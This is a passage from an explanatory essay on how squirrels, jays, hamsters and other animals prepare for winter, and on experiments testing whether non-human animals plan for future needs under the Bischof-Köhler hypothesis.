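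*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) reported similar findings in the same issue of *Nature*. Naoshige Uchida, who led the mouse study with two colleagues, said in Harvard University's account that the groups did their experiments independently and reached the same main conclusions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats the horizon also depends on where the signal arrives in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The horizon is longest in the lower part of the striatum and shortest in the upper outer part.

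All the delays in the mouse experiments were under ten seconds. A neuron would need a discount factor of about 0.99999992 per second to keep half the value of a meal 100 days away. Nobody has reported such a neuron, and these experiments could not have detected one. A brain can avoid needing such a factor by treating the winter as a few large steps, but that requires a model of the seasons, which a young squirrel does not have.

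Selection might instead have made hoarders more patient. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces the discount factor to one circuit's response to its input, which has a positive phase and a larger negative phase. If inherited wiring sets the discount factor, selection can presumably change it. But greater patience would affect everything the squirrel does. A squirrel that a hawk may kill tomorrow should often take a small meal today, and one patient enough to value January's food properly might pass it up. A reward for burying food changes only the decision to bury. Thom and Clayton report that crows and ravens, relatives of the scrub-jay, have waited at most about five minutes for better food in exchange tests. This suggests that storing food for much longer does not depend on a general willingness to wait.

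## Preparing for winter without foresight

Much of how animals prepare for winter requires neither patience nor any idea of the future. The clearest evidence comes from studies of body weight and hibernation, because experimenters can control an animal's light and temperature for months and see which preparations still happen.

### Day length and hormones

Away from the tropics, day length is a more dependable sign of the season than weather or food. *Thyroid Hormone and Seasonal Rhythmicity* (Dardente, Hazlerigg and Ebling, 2014) describes how mammals respond to it. The pineal gland in the brain releases the hormone melatonin at night, so a long winter night produces a long pulse. This pulse acts on part of the pituitary gland, which controls two enzymes in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates appetite, body temperature and reproduction. When days are long, DIO2 makes T3, the active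 form of thyroid hormone. When days are short, DIO3 breaks T3 down, and the low level of T3 puts the animal into its winter state.

The Djungarian, or Siberian, hamster gets through winter by shrinking, since a smaller body needs less food. In *Hypothalamic deiodinase type-3 establishes the period of circannual interval timing in mammals*, Stewart, Liddle and colleagues (2026) moved male hamsters from long days to short ones and kept them there. After 12 weeks the hamsters ate 30 per cent less and weighed 20 per cent less. Their coats turned white, and between weeks 12 and 20 they went into torpor, a temporary drop in body temperature and metabolism that saves energy. After week 20 their appetite and weight began to recover, and by week 28 their summer coats had returned. Short days therefore start the winter changes, but the changes later reverse without longer days.

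Researchers can block this programme or change its length. Dardente and colleagues report that hamsters with a small T3 implant in the hypothalamus kept their appetite and weight on short days and did not go into torpor. Stewart and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt the DIO3 gene in the hypothalamus of a few hamsters. These hamsters lost weight more slowly and regained it sooner, and their cycle took about 27 weeks instead of 32. Some unedited hamsters never responded to short days, and their DIO3 gene was almost inactive. If hamsters lost weight because they expected winter, it would be hard to explain why an implant that keeps T3 high stops them.

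The seasonal change is also separate from ordinary hunger. When Stewart and colleagues took food away from hamsters for 16 hours, the animals lost about 1.5 grams whether their days were long or short. The fast increased the activity of the gene for neuropeptide Y, a hunger signal, but not of the gene for somatostatin, which slows growth and metabolism. Short days increased the activity of the somatostatin gene but not the neuropeptide Y gene.

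This fits well with Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which food is rewarding because it brings the body closer to a setpoint. Short days might lower the hamster's setpoint for weight, so that a hamster at its summer weight would get little reward from eating more. In an animal that fattens for winter, the setpoint would rise instead, and eating would stay rewarding for longer. Reward could then guide each meal, while day length set how much food was rewarding. Nobody measured reward in the hamsters, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, an animal could reach winter with the right amount of fat while caring only about its next meal.

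### Clocks that run for about a year

Some hibernators, including ground squirrels, chipmunks, alpine marmots and bears, go through a cycle of hibernation and weight change about once a year even in constant conditions, without seasonal cues. Biologists call such a cycle circannual. *Spontaneous recurrence of a summer-like diel rhythm in the body temperature* explains that Syrian hamsters, by contrast, hibernate only after months of short days and cold.

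To test for a circannual clock, researchers keep an animal in constant conditions for more than a year and see whether its seasonal cycle continues. *Frequency-modulated timer regulates torpor–arousal cycles during hibernation in distinct small mammalian hibernators* reports that thirteen-lined ground squirrels and Siberian chipmunks went on hibernating about once a year in constant cold and darkness. Seasonal changes can also occur without cold. *Deep Sequencing the Transcriptome Reveals Seasonal Adaptive Mechanisms in a Hibernating Mammal* describes thirteen-lined ground squirrels kept in a Minnesota laboratory at a constant 23°C with 12 hours of light a day. They still gained weight in August and stopped gaining in October, when most of them began short bouts of torpor. These squirrels came from the wild, so they had experienced some natural days before the experiment, but nothing in the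 laboratory signalled that winter was near.

Day length helps to keep the clock accurate, but only if the animal has a pineal gland. *Photic Entrainment Of Circannual Rhythms In Goldenmantled Ground Squirrels* (2000) compared female squirrels whose pineal gland had been removed with others that still had theirs, over three years under light that imitated the natural seasons. Body mass and fertility went through cycles in both groups, but only the squirrels with a pineal gland kept to 365 days. In the second and third years, the weight cycle of the others was significantly shorter than a year and varied more from squirrel to squirrel.

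Circannual rhythms in birds can last for more than ten years in constant conditions, according to *Avian migration clocks in a changing world*, and in songbirds one cycle usually takes about ten months. After three cycles in these conditions, a songbird would be half a year ahead of the real seasons and would prepare for autumn in spring, because it would be following its internal clock rather than anticipating winter.

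Ground squirrels, marmots and bears live on body fat while they hibernate, so they prepare mainly by eating. Chipmunks wake from time to time and eat food they have stored. An internal clock might determine when a chipmunk stores food, but the chipmunk also has to know how to store it.

### Squirrels that have never seen a nut

Tree squirrels are born knowing how to bury a nut. Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, an entry in a German school reference work, describes the classic experiment, in which researchers raised squirrels alone and fed them only powder. When one of these squirrels received its first nut, it behaved just like an experienced animal. It scraped at the ground, put the nut down, covered it and pressed the soil firm.

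The squirrel couldn't have copied this sequence from another squirrel or learned that buried nuts are useful in winter. It also didn't need to discover caching by trial and error, because it could already perform the steps in the right order. We can't tell from this result whether it found any of the steps rewarding.

Squirrels inherit the skill of burying nuts, but they learn to open them efficiently through practice. In *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen* (1956), the ethologist Eibl-Eibesfeldt recalled watching seven squirrels, five bred in captivity and two raised by hand, open their first thick-shelled hazelnuts. They gnawed all over the shell until it happened to break at a thin place. With practice they made fewer unnecessary marks, and eventually every squirrel had an efficient technique. Reward can improve this technique because a squirrel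 gets the kernel as soon as it opens the nut, whereas it may have to wait months for the kernel of a nut it buries.

Squirrels also seem to be born with a way of keeping acorns fresh. White oak acorns germinate soon after they fall, which uses up their stored nutrients, while red oak acorns usually stay dormant until spring. Several species of squirrel bite the embryo out of a white oak acorn before burying it. Xiao and Zhang (2012), in *Behavioural responses to acorn germination by tree squirrels in an old forest*, describe experiments by Michael Steele and colleagues in which grey squirrels with no experience of acorns preferred to store the dormant kind and removed the embryos of germinating ones. To test whether the bite works, Xiao and Zhang planted 175 acorns from which wild squirrels had removed the embryo, along with 50 intact ones. Three months later, most of the bitten acorns had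 not germinated or had produced only a few thin roots, and they were still edible. Since squirrels that have never stored an acorn also remove embryos, they may do so without knowing how acorns spoil.

Young crows and their relatives make the movements of caching before they understand hidden objects. *Development of cognition in corvids* reviews two studies that followed young ravens and scrub-jays as they grew. The birds began pushing objects into the ground before they could find something that was completely hidden. They started to cache properly at about the time they could find hidden objects, or later. When they first pushed objects into the ground, they were therefore unlikely to be hiding them in order to find them later.

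*Squirrels Bury Nuts, But Are They Planning Ahead?* (Chedd, 2009) recounts a conversation in which the psychologist Dan Gilbert took the case against foresight further. He said that less light enters the squirrel's eye as the days shorten, and that this starts a "nut burying program". The inborn sequence supports the idea of a program. Shortening days may make burying more likely, but they can't be the only trigger, because Delgado and colleagues' fox squirrels also buried nuts in summer.

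### Is burying rewarding or automatic?

Scrub-jays go on caching food that they never recover, and Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found that jays without suitable food even hid stones. Either an inborn reward or a fixed response could explain both behaviours. A jay might find hiding things rewarding, or it might automatically hide any small object when it has somewhere to put it.

Appetite affects caching differently in jays and squirrels. Clayton and Dickinson fed jays peanuts or dog kibble as a powder, which the birds could eat but not hide. The jays then cached less in general, and especially less of the food they had just eaten. Squirrels don't cache until they are full, so Jacobs (1991) began an experiment by giving each one 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts. In both species, caching depends on how the animal feels now, not on how hungry it will be in January. The jays' result also counts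 against the simplest kind of fixed response, in which any spare item triggers hiding. But appetite might be one of the triggers of a more complicated fixed response, so an inborn reward isn't the only explanation left.

A lever experiment could separate the two. Suppose a sated squirrel has two levers. The left lever delivers an acorn and a tray of soil, and the right lever delivers an acorn and a tray of soil under wire mesh, where the squirrel can't dig. The experimenter removes every acorn before the squirrel can eat it or dig it up again. If burying is rewarding, the squirrel should learn to press the left lever more often, and it should switch sides when the experimenter swaps the trays. If burying is only a response to a nut and loose soil, the squirrel will bury an acorn whenever the left lever happens to provide the chance, but it won't learn to prefer that lever. (Squirrels might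 simply like digging, so the experiment would also need a lever that delivers soil without an acorn.)

Recordings from dopamine neurons could also test whether covering a nut is an inborn reward. In Schultz's monkeys, these neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. If covering a nut is an inborn reward, a squirrel's dopamine neurons should fire as it finishes covering its first nut. After the squirrel has covered many nuts, the neurons should instead fire at an earlier event, such as finding loose soil.

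The movements may also be fixed while reward influences how often the animal starts them. A completely fixed sequence tends to be fragile. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre found that even a slight disturbance could upset the whole routine of solitary wasps stocking their nests with food for their young. Squirrels are more adaptable, since they change where they bury a nut and how long they spend on it, but flexible inborn rules could produce that too.

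### When hoarding pays

Natural selection will favour caching, whether it is rewarding or automatic, only if hoarders do better than animals that leave the storing to others. Malte Andersson and John Krebs worked out the condition for this in 1978. As Schrom (2013) explains it in *Raumanalyse von scatter-hoarding am Beispiel von Eichhörnchen (Sciurus vulgaris) im Spätherbst*, animals that scatter their stores must be more likely than other foragers to find them.

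In a hypothetical wood with ten squirrels, nine bury 100 nuts each, which takes each of them effort worth 10 nuts, and the tenth buries nothing. In one version, every squirrel, including the hoarder itself, finds 8 of each hoarder's nuts. In the other, each hoarder remembers its hiding places and recovers 40 of its own nuts, while every other squirrel finds 4 of them.

| | All squirrels equally likely to find a nut | Hoarders remember their own nuts |
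|---|---|---|
| Hoarder: own nuts recovered | 8 | 40 |
| Hoarder: nuts found in the other eight stores | 64 | 32 |
| Hoarder: cost of burying | −10 | −10 |
| **Hoarder: total** | **62** | **62** |
| **Non-hoarder: total** | **72** | **36** |

The hoarders end up with the same amount either way, but the squirrel that buries nothing does better than they do in the first version and much worse in the second. In general, hoarding pays if

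$$n\,(p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}) > C$$

where $n$ is the number of nuts a hoarder buries, $p_{\text{own}}$ is its chance of recovering each one, $p_{\text{other}}$ is the chance that any particular other squirrel finds it, and $C$ is the cost of burying them all. In the first version, all ten squirrels would have 70 nuts each if they all hoarded, and none if nobody did. Hoarding would still die out, because a squirrel that stopped would always gain by it.

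Squirrels do have an advantage in finding their own nuts. In the 1991 experiment, eight hand-raised grey squirrels each buried ten nuts in the same enclosure. Lucia Jacobs told Scientific American (*Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?*) that when the squirrels returned several days later, they recovered twice as many of their own nuts as of another squirrel's. A two-to-one ratio is enough only if the advantage outweighs what a squirrel loses by hoarding. If a hoarder in the example found 16 of its own nuts and every other squirrel found 8 of them, the difference of 8 would not make up for the loss of 10.

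The share of nuts that squirrels recover in the wild varies widely. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* (2021) cites one report of grey squirrels recovering up to 95 per cent of their nuts and another of them recovering as little as 26 per cent in years with a heavy crop. Even 26 per cent would be enough in the example, provided each of the other squirrels found fewer than 16 nuts in every 100. Schrom cites evidence that finding more caches improves fitness, since red squirrels that recover more of them weigh more and live longer, and the females raise more young.

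*The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) reviews how squirrels also make theft harder. North American red squirrels keep their cones in one large store and defend it. Grey squirrels scatter their nuts, turn their backs on other squirrels while burying them, and put their favourite foods in open places, where thieves face a greater risk from predators. In an English study, grey squirrels followed established rules of thumb when choosing between open and sheltered places, although this behaviour looks like careful planning. They did not respond to signs of how dangerous each place was at the time.

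If selection favours hoarding because of winter famine, species with harder winters should depend more on hoarding. Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025), in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, tested this in the crow family. They searched the literature on 128 species, surveyed people who worked with or watched the birds, and found information on caching for 63. They classed 21 species as specialists, which mainly store seeds and nuts in season and recover them much later. Another 34 were generalists, which hide many kinds of food all year round, for short periods. Three species never or rarely cached, and the other five cached but didn't fit either group clearly. Clark's nutcracker, an extreme specialist, hides between 20,000 and more than 100,000 seeds each autumn.

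In a statistical comparison of 50 species that accounted for how closely they are related, specialists tended to be smaller and to live further from the equator. Both findings fit the theory, because food shortages are usually more seasonal at high latitudes, and small animals burn more energy for their weight, so they starve sooner. But the evidence is not strong. The plausible range for each effect only just excludes zero, about half of all corvid species had no caching records, and Daw and colleagues rated nearly a third of their classifications as unreliable. They also found no effect of diet, habitat or whether a species breeds in pairs or groups.

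### Fat as insurance

Neighbours can't steal an animal's body fat, but the animal has to carry it everywhere. A heavier bird is probably slower to escape a hawk, so the best weight depends on how likely a food shortage is. According to the insurance account of body fat, animals should carry more fat when their food supply is unpredictable, even if they get the same amount of food on average.

Experiments and field records from birds support both sides of this trade-off. Ekman and Hake reported in 1990 that captive greenfinches increased their reserves when food became unpredictable. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins found in 1995 that British great tits were lighter when sparrowhawks were common. Neither response requires a bird to imagine future scarcity. A few missed meals could raise the weight at which it stops feeling hungry, much as day length may do in hamsters.

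Daniel Nettle, Clare Andrews and Melissa Bateson applied the account to people in 2017. They suggested that uncertainty about food, as well as its abundance, leads people to gain weight. To test this, they combined 125 studies of body weight and food insecurity (being unable to count on having enough to eat). They found a link between food insecurity and high body weight only among adult women in high-income countries.

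That exception is a serious difficulty, because the account should apply to men and children as well. It is easier to explain why the link is missing in poorer countries, where people may not have enough spare food to gain weight even if their appetite increases. The studies also compared different people without changing anyone's food supply, so poverty might explain the link in another way. For instance, the cheapest food is often high in calories. Nettle and colleagues themselves concluded that insurance could be only part of an explanation of obesity. The evidence from birds is stronger, because experimenters controlled the food.

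### When conditions change

Because inherited preparations reflect past conditions, they can outlast their usefulness. Xiao and Zhang looked for an example in a forest in southwest China where white oaks had been absent for at least several hundred years. They put out groups of 50 tagged acorns for wild red-cheeked squirrels, which had almost certainly never encountered a white oak acorn. The squirrels stored more of the dormant acorns and often bit the embryos out of the white oak ones, especially those that had begun to germinate. The inherited response had lasted for centuries without being useful, but it does little or no harm to a squirrel that never encounters a white oak acorn.

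Other outdated preparations can be deadly. Snowshoe hares, like Djungarian hamsters, turn white when the days shorten, whether or not snow has fallen. Zimova, Mills and Nowak tracked radio-collared wild hares and estimated in 2016 that being white on bare ground cut a hare's weekly chance of survival by up to 7 per cent. As winters with little snow become more common, more hares will be conspicuous for longer, unless selection changes the timing of their moult.

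Storing food can also fail to prevent a shortage. Daw and colleagues note that Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays rely so heavily on particular trees that a poor seed crop can force them to leave their breeding range or skip a breeding season. Grey jays in Canada store perishable food, such as meat and berries, and depend on the cold to preserve it. Waite and Strickland reported in 2006 that grey jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario, bred later and less successfully after warm autumns, and suggested that the birds' stores had rotted. The evidence is a correlation, and warm autumns could harm the birds in other ways. But if this explanation is right, a jay can do everything that worked for its ancestors and still run short of food in late winter. It might avoid this if it could learn from spoiled food, as scrub-jays do in experiments when they stop storing a food that they keep finding inedible.

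## Experiments on whether animals plan for future needs

Hamsters and squirrels can prepare for winter without foresight, but this doesn't rule out foresight in other animals. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is the stronger claim that non-human animals can't anticipate a need they don't currently feel and act to meet it. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, traces this form of the hypothesis to a 1985 chapter by Doris Bischof-Köhler on the evolution of human motivation.

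The hypothesis is compatible with a lot of clever behaviour. *Bird Plans* (Milius) gives the example of a cat lurking by a mouse hole, which is already hunting and so isn't planning a future hunt. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes cuttlefish that waited between about 50 and 130 seconds for better prey, but they wanted the prey the whole time, so they weren't planning for a future need either. A cat that had just eaten and then secured a mouse for the next day would be a counterexample.

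The psychologist Endel Tulving based a test on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a party where everyone is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. Pendleton and Clayton write that to pass the spoon test, an individual has to recall a particular past episode, imagine a possible future one and act now to prepare for it. The individual also has to act somewhere other than where the need will arise, since a child who picks up a spoon with the pudding in front of her may only be responding to the pudding.

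### Three explanations to exclude

Suppose a squirrel in a laboratory buries its nuts in the one room where it will be hungry tomorrow. Before calling this foresight, we have to exclude three simpler explanations:

- **An inborn tendency.** Squirrels may inherit a rule, or an evolved reward, that happens to favour that room, for instance because its soil is softer. The experimenter can prevent this by choosing at random which room will be the hungry one.
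- **A present desire.** The squirrel may already be hungry, or already want that kind of nut. The experimenter has to make the present desire differ from the future one, and preferably make the two favour opposite choices.
- **Past reinforcement of the same act.** The squirrel may have buried nuts in that room before and eaten them when it was hungry, so that burying there has become a habit. The test therefore has to be its first chance to do so.

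The last condition allows some learning. To plan, an animal needs to know from experience that the room has no food in the morning, but it must not already have learned that burying nuts there is rewarded. In practice it is hard to give an animal one kind of experience without the other.

### Breakfast for scrub-jays

In the best-known experiment, published in 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge tested eight western scrub-jays, the same species that hid worms in Thom and Clayton's study. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* describes the procedure. The jays went without food overnight, and in the morning the experimenters shut each bird in a room at one end of its cage for two hours. The birds always got breakfast in one end room and never in the other. In the evenings they got only powdered food, which they could eat but not hide, so they had no chance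 to learn that storing food in either room was useful.

Then, on a single evening, the experimenters served whole pine nuts and let the jays into both rooms. The birds hid 16.3 items on average in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. If jays had no preference between the rooms, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty (*t* = 3.01 with 7 degrees of freedom, *p* = 0.02). With only eight birds, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 2 items to about 19. The birds also varied enough that we would expect roughly one jay in seven to prefer the breakfast room.

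Because the food was powdered and the jays were tested on only one evening, past rewards for storing food in that room cannot explain their behaviour. The experiment also rules out an inborn preference for a particular kind of room, although jays might inherit a more general rule, such as storing food wherever they have gone hungry.

The experiment less clearly rules out present desire. The jays could eat as much as they liked that evening, and Pendleton and Clayton describe them as sated. But a bird might feel hungry again when it enters a room where it has repeatedly gone hungry. Since jays cache less after a meal, a jay that felt hungrier in one room might cache more there without thinking about the morning.

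Raby and colleagues' second experiment deals with part of this problem. Both rooms now provided breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other always had dog kibble. When the jays could store both foods in the evening, they put more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. Neither room had left them without breakfast, so an association between a room and hunger can't easily explain their choices. A tendency to store each food where it has been scarce would still explain them.

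The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Milius that these were the first results in any animal to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously". Thomas Suddendorf, who had criticised earlier studies, called the experiment the first test to provide strong evidence of planning. He and Clayton agreed that it doesn't show whether jays plan as people do, by imagining themselves in the future.

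### Canada jays do the opposite

Researchers at Western University in Ontario tried the procedure on Canada jays, also known as grey jays, whose stores may rot in a warm autumn. *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) reports that the jays cached in the place where food was usually available. The researchers suggest that scientists reconsider whether "complex cognition" is needed to explain caching in jays.

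A small experiment can easily fail to replicate by chance. If the true effect were exactly as large as the one found in the scrub-jays, another experiment with eight birds would reach the usual threshold for significance only about three times in four. But a chance failure would normally show a weak preference or none, and these birds preferred the other room.

One possible explanation is that Canada jays learn to like the room where they have eaten, and take their food there. This would be ordinary associative learning, and it would lead a bird to put food in the room where it is given breakfast rather than the one where it will go without. The scrub-jays must have been doing something else, since the same process would have drawn them to the breakfast room too. Another possibility is that Canada jays, which store food for a whole winter, don't treat two hours without breakfast as a shortage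 worth preparing for.

In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive jays preferred to hide food in conifers, which help preserve it, varied their defences with the risk of theft, and adjusted the nutrients in what they stored. Canada jays also feed stored food to their young. A species can therefore depend heavily on stored food, and choose well where to put it, yet fail a test of planning for the next morning. This fits the view that hoarding depends mostly on evolved preferences.

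Experiments on Eurasian jays, which also live on stored food through a long winter, have had mixed results. In earlier experiments, the jays stored more food where it would otherwise be missing later. But in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) found that jays spread food evenly between locations, which supported neither planning nor the rival explanation being tested.

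### Full of peanuts now, full of kibble later

Some experiments use specific satiety to separate present from future desires. An animal that has eaten a lot of one food wants less of it for a while, but may still want other foods. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) used this effect with scrub-jays. In one arrangement, a jay fills up on peanuts and can then store peanuts and kibble. Before it gets its stores back, the experimenters fill it up on kibble. The jay therefore prefers kibble when it stores the food, but will want peanuts when it recovers it.

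On the first trial the jays stored less of the food they had just eaten, as expected from their present desire. This doesn't count against planning, because they couldn't yet know what they would be full of later. On the second and third trials they switched towards the food they would want at recovery, even though they had just eaten their fill of it. If the switch is real, neither present desire nor a fixed inborn rule of always storing what they currently want can explain it, because both would favour the other food.

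*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports an objection from Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who argued that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. A food can make up a larger share of what a jay stores without the jay preferring to store it. If a jay stores 4 peanuts and 12 pieces of kibble on its first trial, and 4 of each on its second, the share of peanuts rises from 25 to 50 per cent even though the number of peanuts stays the same. The jay may only have learned that kibble was disappointing last time.

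Past reinforcement is the larger problem. The jays changed what they stored only after they had recovered some food, and Amodio and colleagues note that birds in satiety experiments may simply have repeated what had been rewarding the first time. A jay that enjoyed its few peanuts at the first recovery and ignored the kibble had reason to store peanuts again, even if it could not predict its appetite. This experiment is therefore better at ruling out present desire than past reinforcement, while the reverse is true of the breakfast experiment.

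Cheke and Clayton (2012) made the task harder for Eurasian jays by giving them two future desires to prepare for. The birds stored two foods in two trays. They would get one tray back when they were full of the first food and the other when they were full of the second. A bird that followed its present desire, or had merely learned to store whatever it was full of, would treat both trays alike. The jays instead favoured, in each tray, the food they would want when that tray came back. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) includes this result in its evidence on planning in the crow family, along with the failure of the Canada jays. But the Eurasian jays had again recovered food from the trays between trials, so they might have learned separately that storing peanuts was rewarded in one tray and storing kibble in the other.

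An experimenter could combine the strengths of both designs. On several mornings a jay would eat powdered peanuts until it was full and then spend two hours in a red room, and on other mornings it would fill up on powdered kibble before going into a blue room. It would have nothing to store on any of these days. One evening, full of powdered peanuts, it would get its only chance to store whole peanuts and whole kibble in either room. Its present desire would be for kibble everywhere, and it would have no past stores to learn from. A jay that predicted its own appetite should still put more peanuts in the blue room than in the red. (The experimenter would have to check that the blue room had not itself come to arouse a desire for peanuts.)

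### Salty choices and later thirst

Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) gave two squirrel monkeys a choice between one date and four. Eating dates makes the monkeys thirsty, but they normally took four. The experimenters then began removing the monkeys' water at the time of the choice, returning it after half an hour if a monkey took one date and after three hours if it took four. The monkeys were not thirsty when they chose, since they had been free to drink until then, but over repeated trials they came to prefer the single date.

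The link between the number of dates and the return of the water was arbitrary, so no inborn tendency could have prepared the monkeys for it. Present desire also explains the result poorly, because four dates are more attractive than one to a monkey that isn't thirsty. But the monkeys' choices changed gradually, and the long thirst that followed each choice of four dates could have punished that choice little by little. Raby and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier work, in which animals had acted for the future only after extensive reinforcement.

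Rats faced a similar choice in the same study and kept taking the larger amount. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) lists rats and rhesus macaques among the animals that have failed tests of planning for a future need, and squirrel monkeys among those that have passed. The macaques' failure suggests that a primate can be clever without having foresight.

It is hard to say exactly what these animals lack. Learning by reinforcement would be difficult for them, because the water returns so long after the choice. Even a perfect planner might take the four dates, depending on how unpleasant it finds thirst. Suppose each date adds 1 unit of value and each half-hour of thirst subtracts $c$. Choosing one date is then worth $1 - c$ and choosing four is worth $4 - 6c$, so one date is better only if $c$ is more than 0.6. If $c$ is lower than that, even a perfect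 planner should keep choosing four, and the experimenter will record its choice as a failure to plan.

Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give another reason to interpret failures cautiously. Gibbons once seemed much worse than other apes at using a stick to pull in food. But gibbons live in trees and their hands are badly shaped for picking things up off the ground. When the experimenter placed the objects at shoulder height, gibbons did as well as the other apes. The macaques may have had a comparable difficulty. Still, if we excuse every failure this way, no result could count in favour of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The failures are at least evidence that planning for a later thirst doesn't come easily to these species, even with practice.

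### Tools for another day

In ape research, the closest equivalent to Tulving's spoon is a tool that an animal must choose and keep for later use. Mulcahy and Call (2006) first taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. In the test, the apes could not reach the food in the apparatus, but they could choose from suitable and unsuitable tools in the room. A keeper then moved them to a waiting room for an hour and removed any tools they had left behind. An ape could get the food only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back. The apes did this more often than expected by chance. Two of them also succeeded when they had to keep the tool overnight for 14 hours, and in another version apes chose suitable tools without the apparatus in sight.

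Apes don't inherit a habit of carrying that particular tool to a waiting room, so an inborn tendency is an unlikely explanation. Mulcahy and Call also tested one explanation based on reinforcement, that the apes carried a tool only because they had learned that tools go with food. In a control experiment, other apes could earn food by bringing the tool back, but had no apparatus to use it on. They brought it back much less often than the apes in the main experiments. Those apes still had some chance to learn the whole routine over repeated trials.

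The apes could still have been acting on a present desire, since they presumably wanted the food when they picked up the tool, as they did when they came back. Later studies have the same problem. Boyle and Brown describe chimpanzees and orangutans that chose a tool for use in another room, sometimes over an immediate reward. This shows self-control, but not that they were acting for a desire they did not yet have.

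Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) set similar tasks for five ravens. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to exchange a token with a person for food. They then had to pick the stone or the token from a tray of other objects and keep it until the box or the person came back. They succeeded after delays of 15 minutes and 17 hours, and often chose the useful object over a small piece of food available immediately. Ravens don't use tools or barter in the wild, so the result can't be a by-product of inborn caching rules, which is how some critics had explained the jays' behaviour.

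The ravens' patience is surprising if they discount food as steeply as the pigeons in choice tests did. With $k$ at 3 per second, a reward 15 minutes away would have to be about 2,700 times as large as an immediate one to be equally attractive. Ravens may discount less, or they may imagine the later meal. But the stone and the token had already brought them food many times, so each could also have become a secondary reward. That would explain why a raven would choose a stone over food, even though ravens in ordinary exchange tests have waited only a few minutes. The experiment therefore rules out neither past reinforcement nor present desire as an explanation.

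In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tried to rule out success through a preference for one object. Their crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects 5 minutes later, and got access to the apparatus 10 minutes after that. Each kind of apparatus needed a different tool, so a crow had to remember which one it had seen. The crows chose the right tool and passed over tools that had been useful before. But they had practised the sequence beforehand, and they would have wanted the food at any point during those 15 minutes. Suddendorf and Clayton, who had disagreed about the jays, both co-wrote the paper.

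### Two possible futures at once

Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, tested a different part of planning, which is preparing for more than one possible outcome. An experimenter drops a piece of food into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it may come out of either of two openings. Covering one opening catches the food only half the time, so an animal that understands that both outcomes are possible should cover both. In the original version of this task, four-year-old children covered both openings immediately, whereas great apes covered one. Later studies of apes and other primates have given mixed results.

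The subjects were twelve Asian elephants, aged 4 to 58, in Lampang, Thailand. They first learned to catch food from a straight tube. Each then had about 180 trials with a forked tube, and about 180 more with a partner. To cover both openings, an elephant had to scoop its trunk under them, and any food it missed rolled out of reach. Hope and colleagues gave no demonstrations, because elephants probably rely more on smell than on sight when foraging. The researchers expected an elephant that understood the problem to find the solution within a few trials and keep using it.

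Only one elephant, a 16-year-old female called Nammei, did anything like this. She covered both openings in 89 of her 299 solo trials (30 per cent). The other eleven elephants did so in 16 of 1,978 solo trials (under 1 per cent), and a trunk can bend across both openings by accident. Four elephants never covered both, alone or with a partner. If Nammei caught the food whenever it came out of an opening she had covered, her mixture of methods would have brought her about 65 per cent of it, and covering both every time would have brought her all of it. She covered both less often when she shared the tube with another elephant, in 16 of 252 trials, although competition for food that they couldn't share might have given her more reason to.

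Nammei's scooping was not an inborn response to forked tubes. But she wanted the apple when she put out her trunk, and covering both openings earned her apple whenever it worked, so the result doesn't rule out present desire or past reinforcement. The task doesn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the food arrived seconds later. It is still relevant to scarcity, because an animal can't know whether a winter will be mild or severe. A squirrel that stores enough for a severe winter is prepared for either, but so is one that stores a lot every autumn because burying is rewarding.

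### What each experiment excludes

Sorting the positive results by the three simpler explanations shows that none of them clearly excludes all three:

| Experiment | Inborn tendency | Present desire | Past reinforcement of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub-jays, breakfast or none | Excluded, except for a general rule about scarcity | Partly excluded | Excluded |
| Scrub-jays, peanuts or kibble for breakfast | Excluded, except for a general rule about scarcity | Partly excluded | Open |
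| Scrub-jays, full of one food | Excluded | Excluded, if the shift counts as a preference | Open |
| Eurasian jays, two trays | Excluded | Excluded | Open |
| Squirrel monkeys, dates and thirst | Excluded | Excluded | Open |
| Apes, saved tools | Excluded | Open | Partly excluded |
| Ravens, stones and tokens | Excluded | Open | Open |
| Boeckle and colleagues, crows | Excluded | Open | Partly excluded |
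| Hope and colleagues, elephants | Excluded | Open | Open |

The breakfast and two-tray experiments have different weaknesses, which gives some support to the case for foresight. A sceptic has to explain the first by a rule about scarcity or by hunger that a room arouses, and the second by habits. Foresight would explain both, but it would have to be a kind of foresight that Canada jays lack or don't use.

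The evidence from jays and from two squirrel monkeys challenges the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Zentall concludes that the evidence from jays, apes and ravens is inconsistent with it, but this goes too far for the apes and ravens, because their need was the same before and after.

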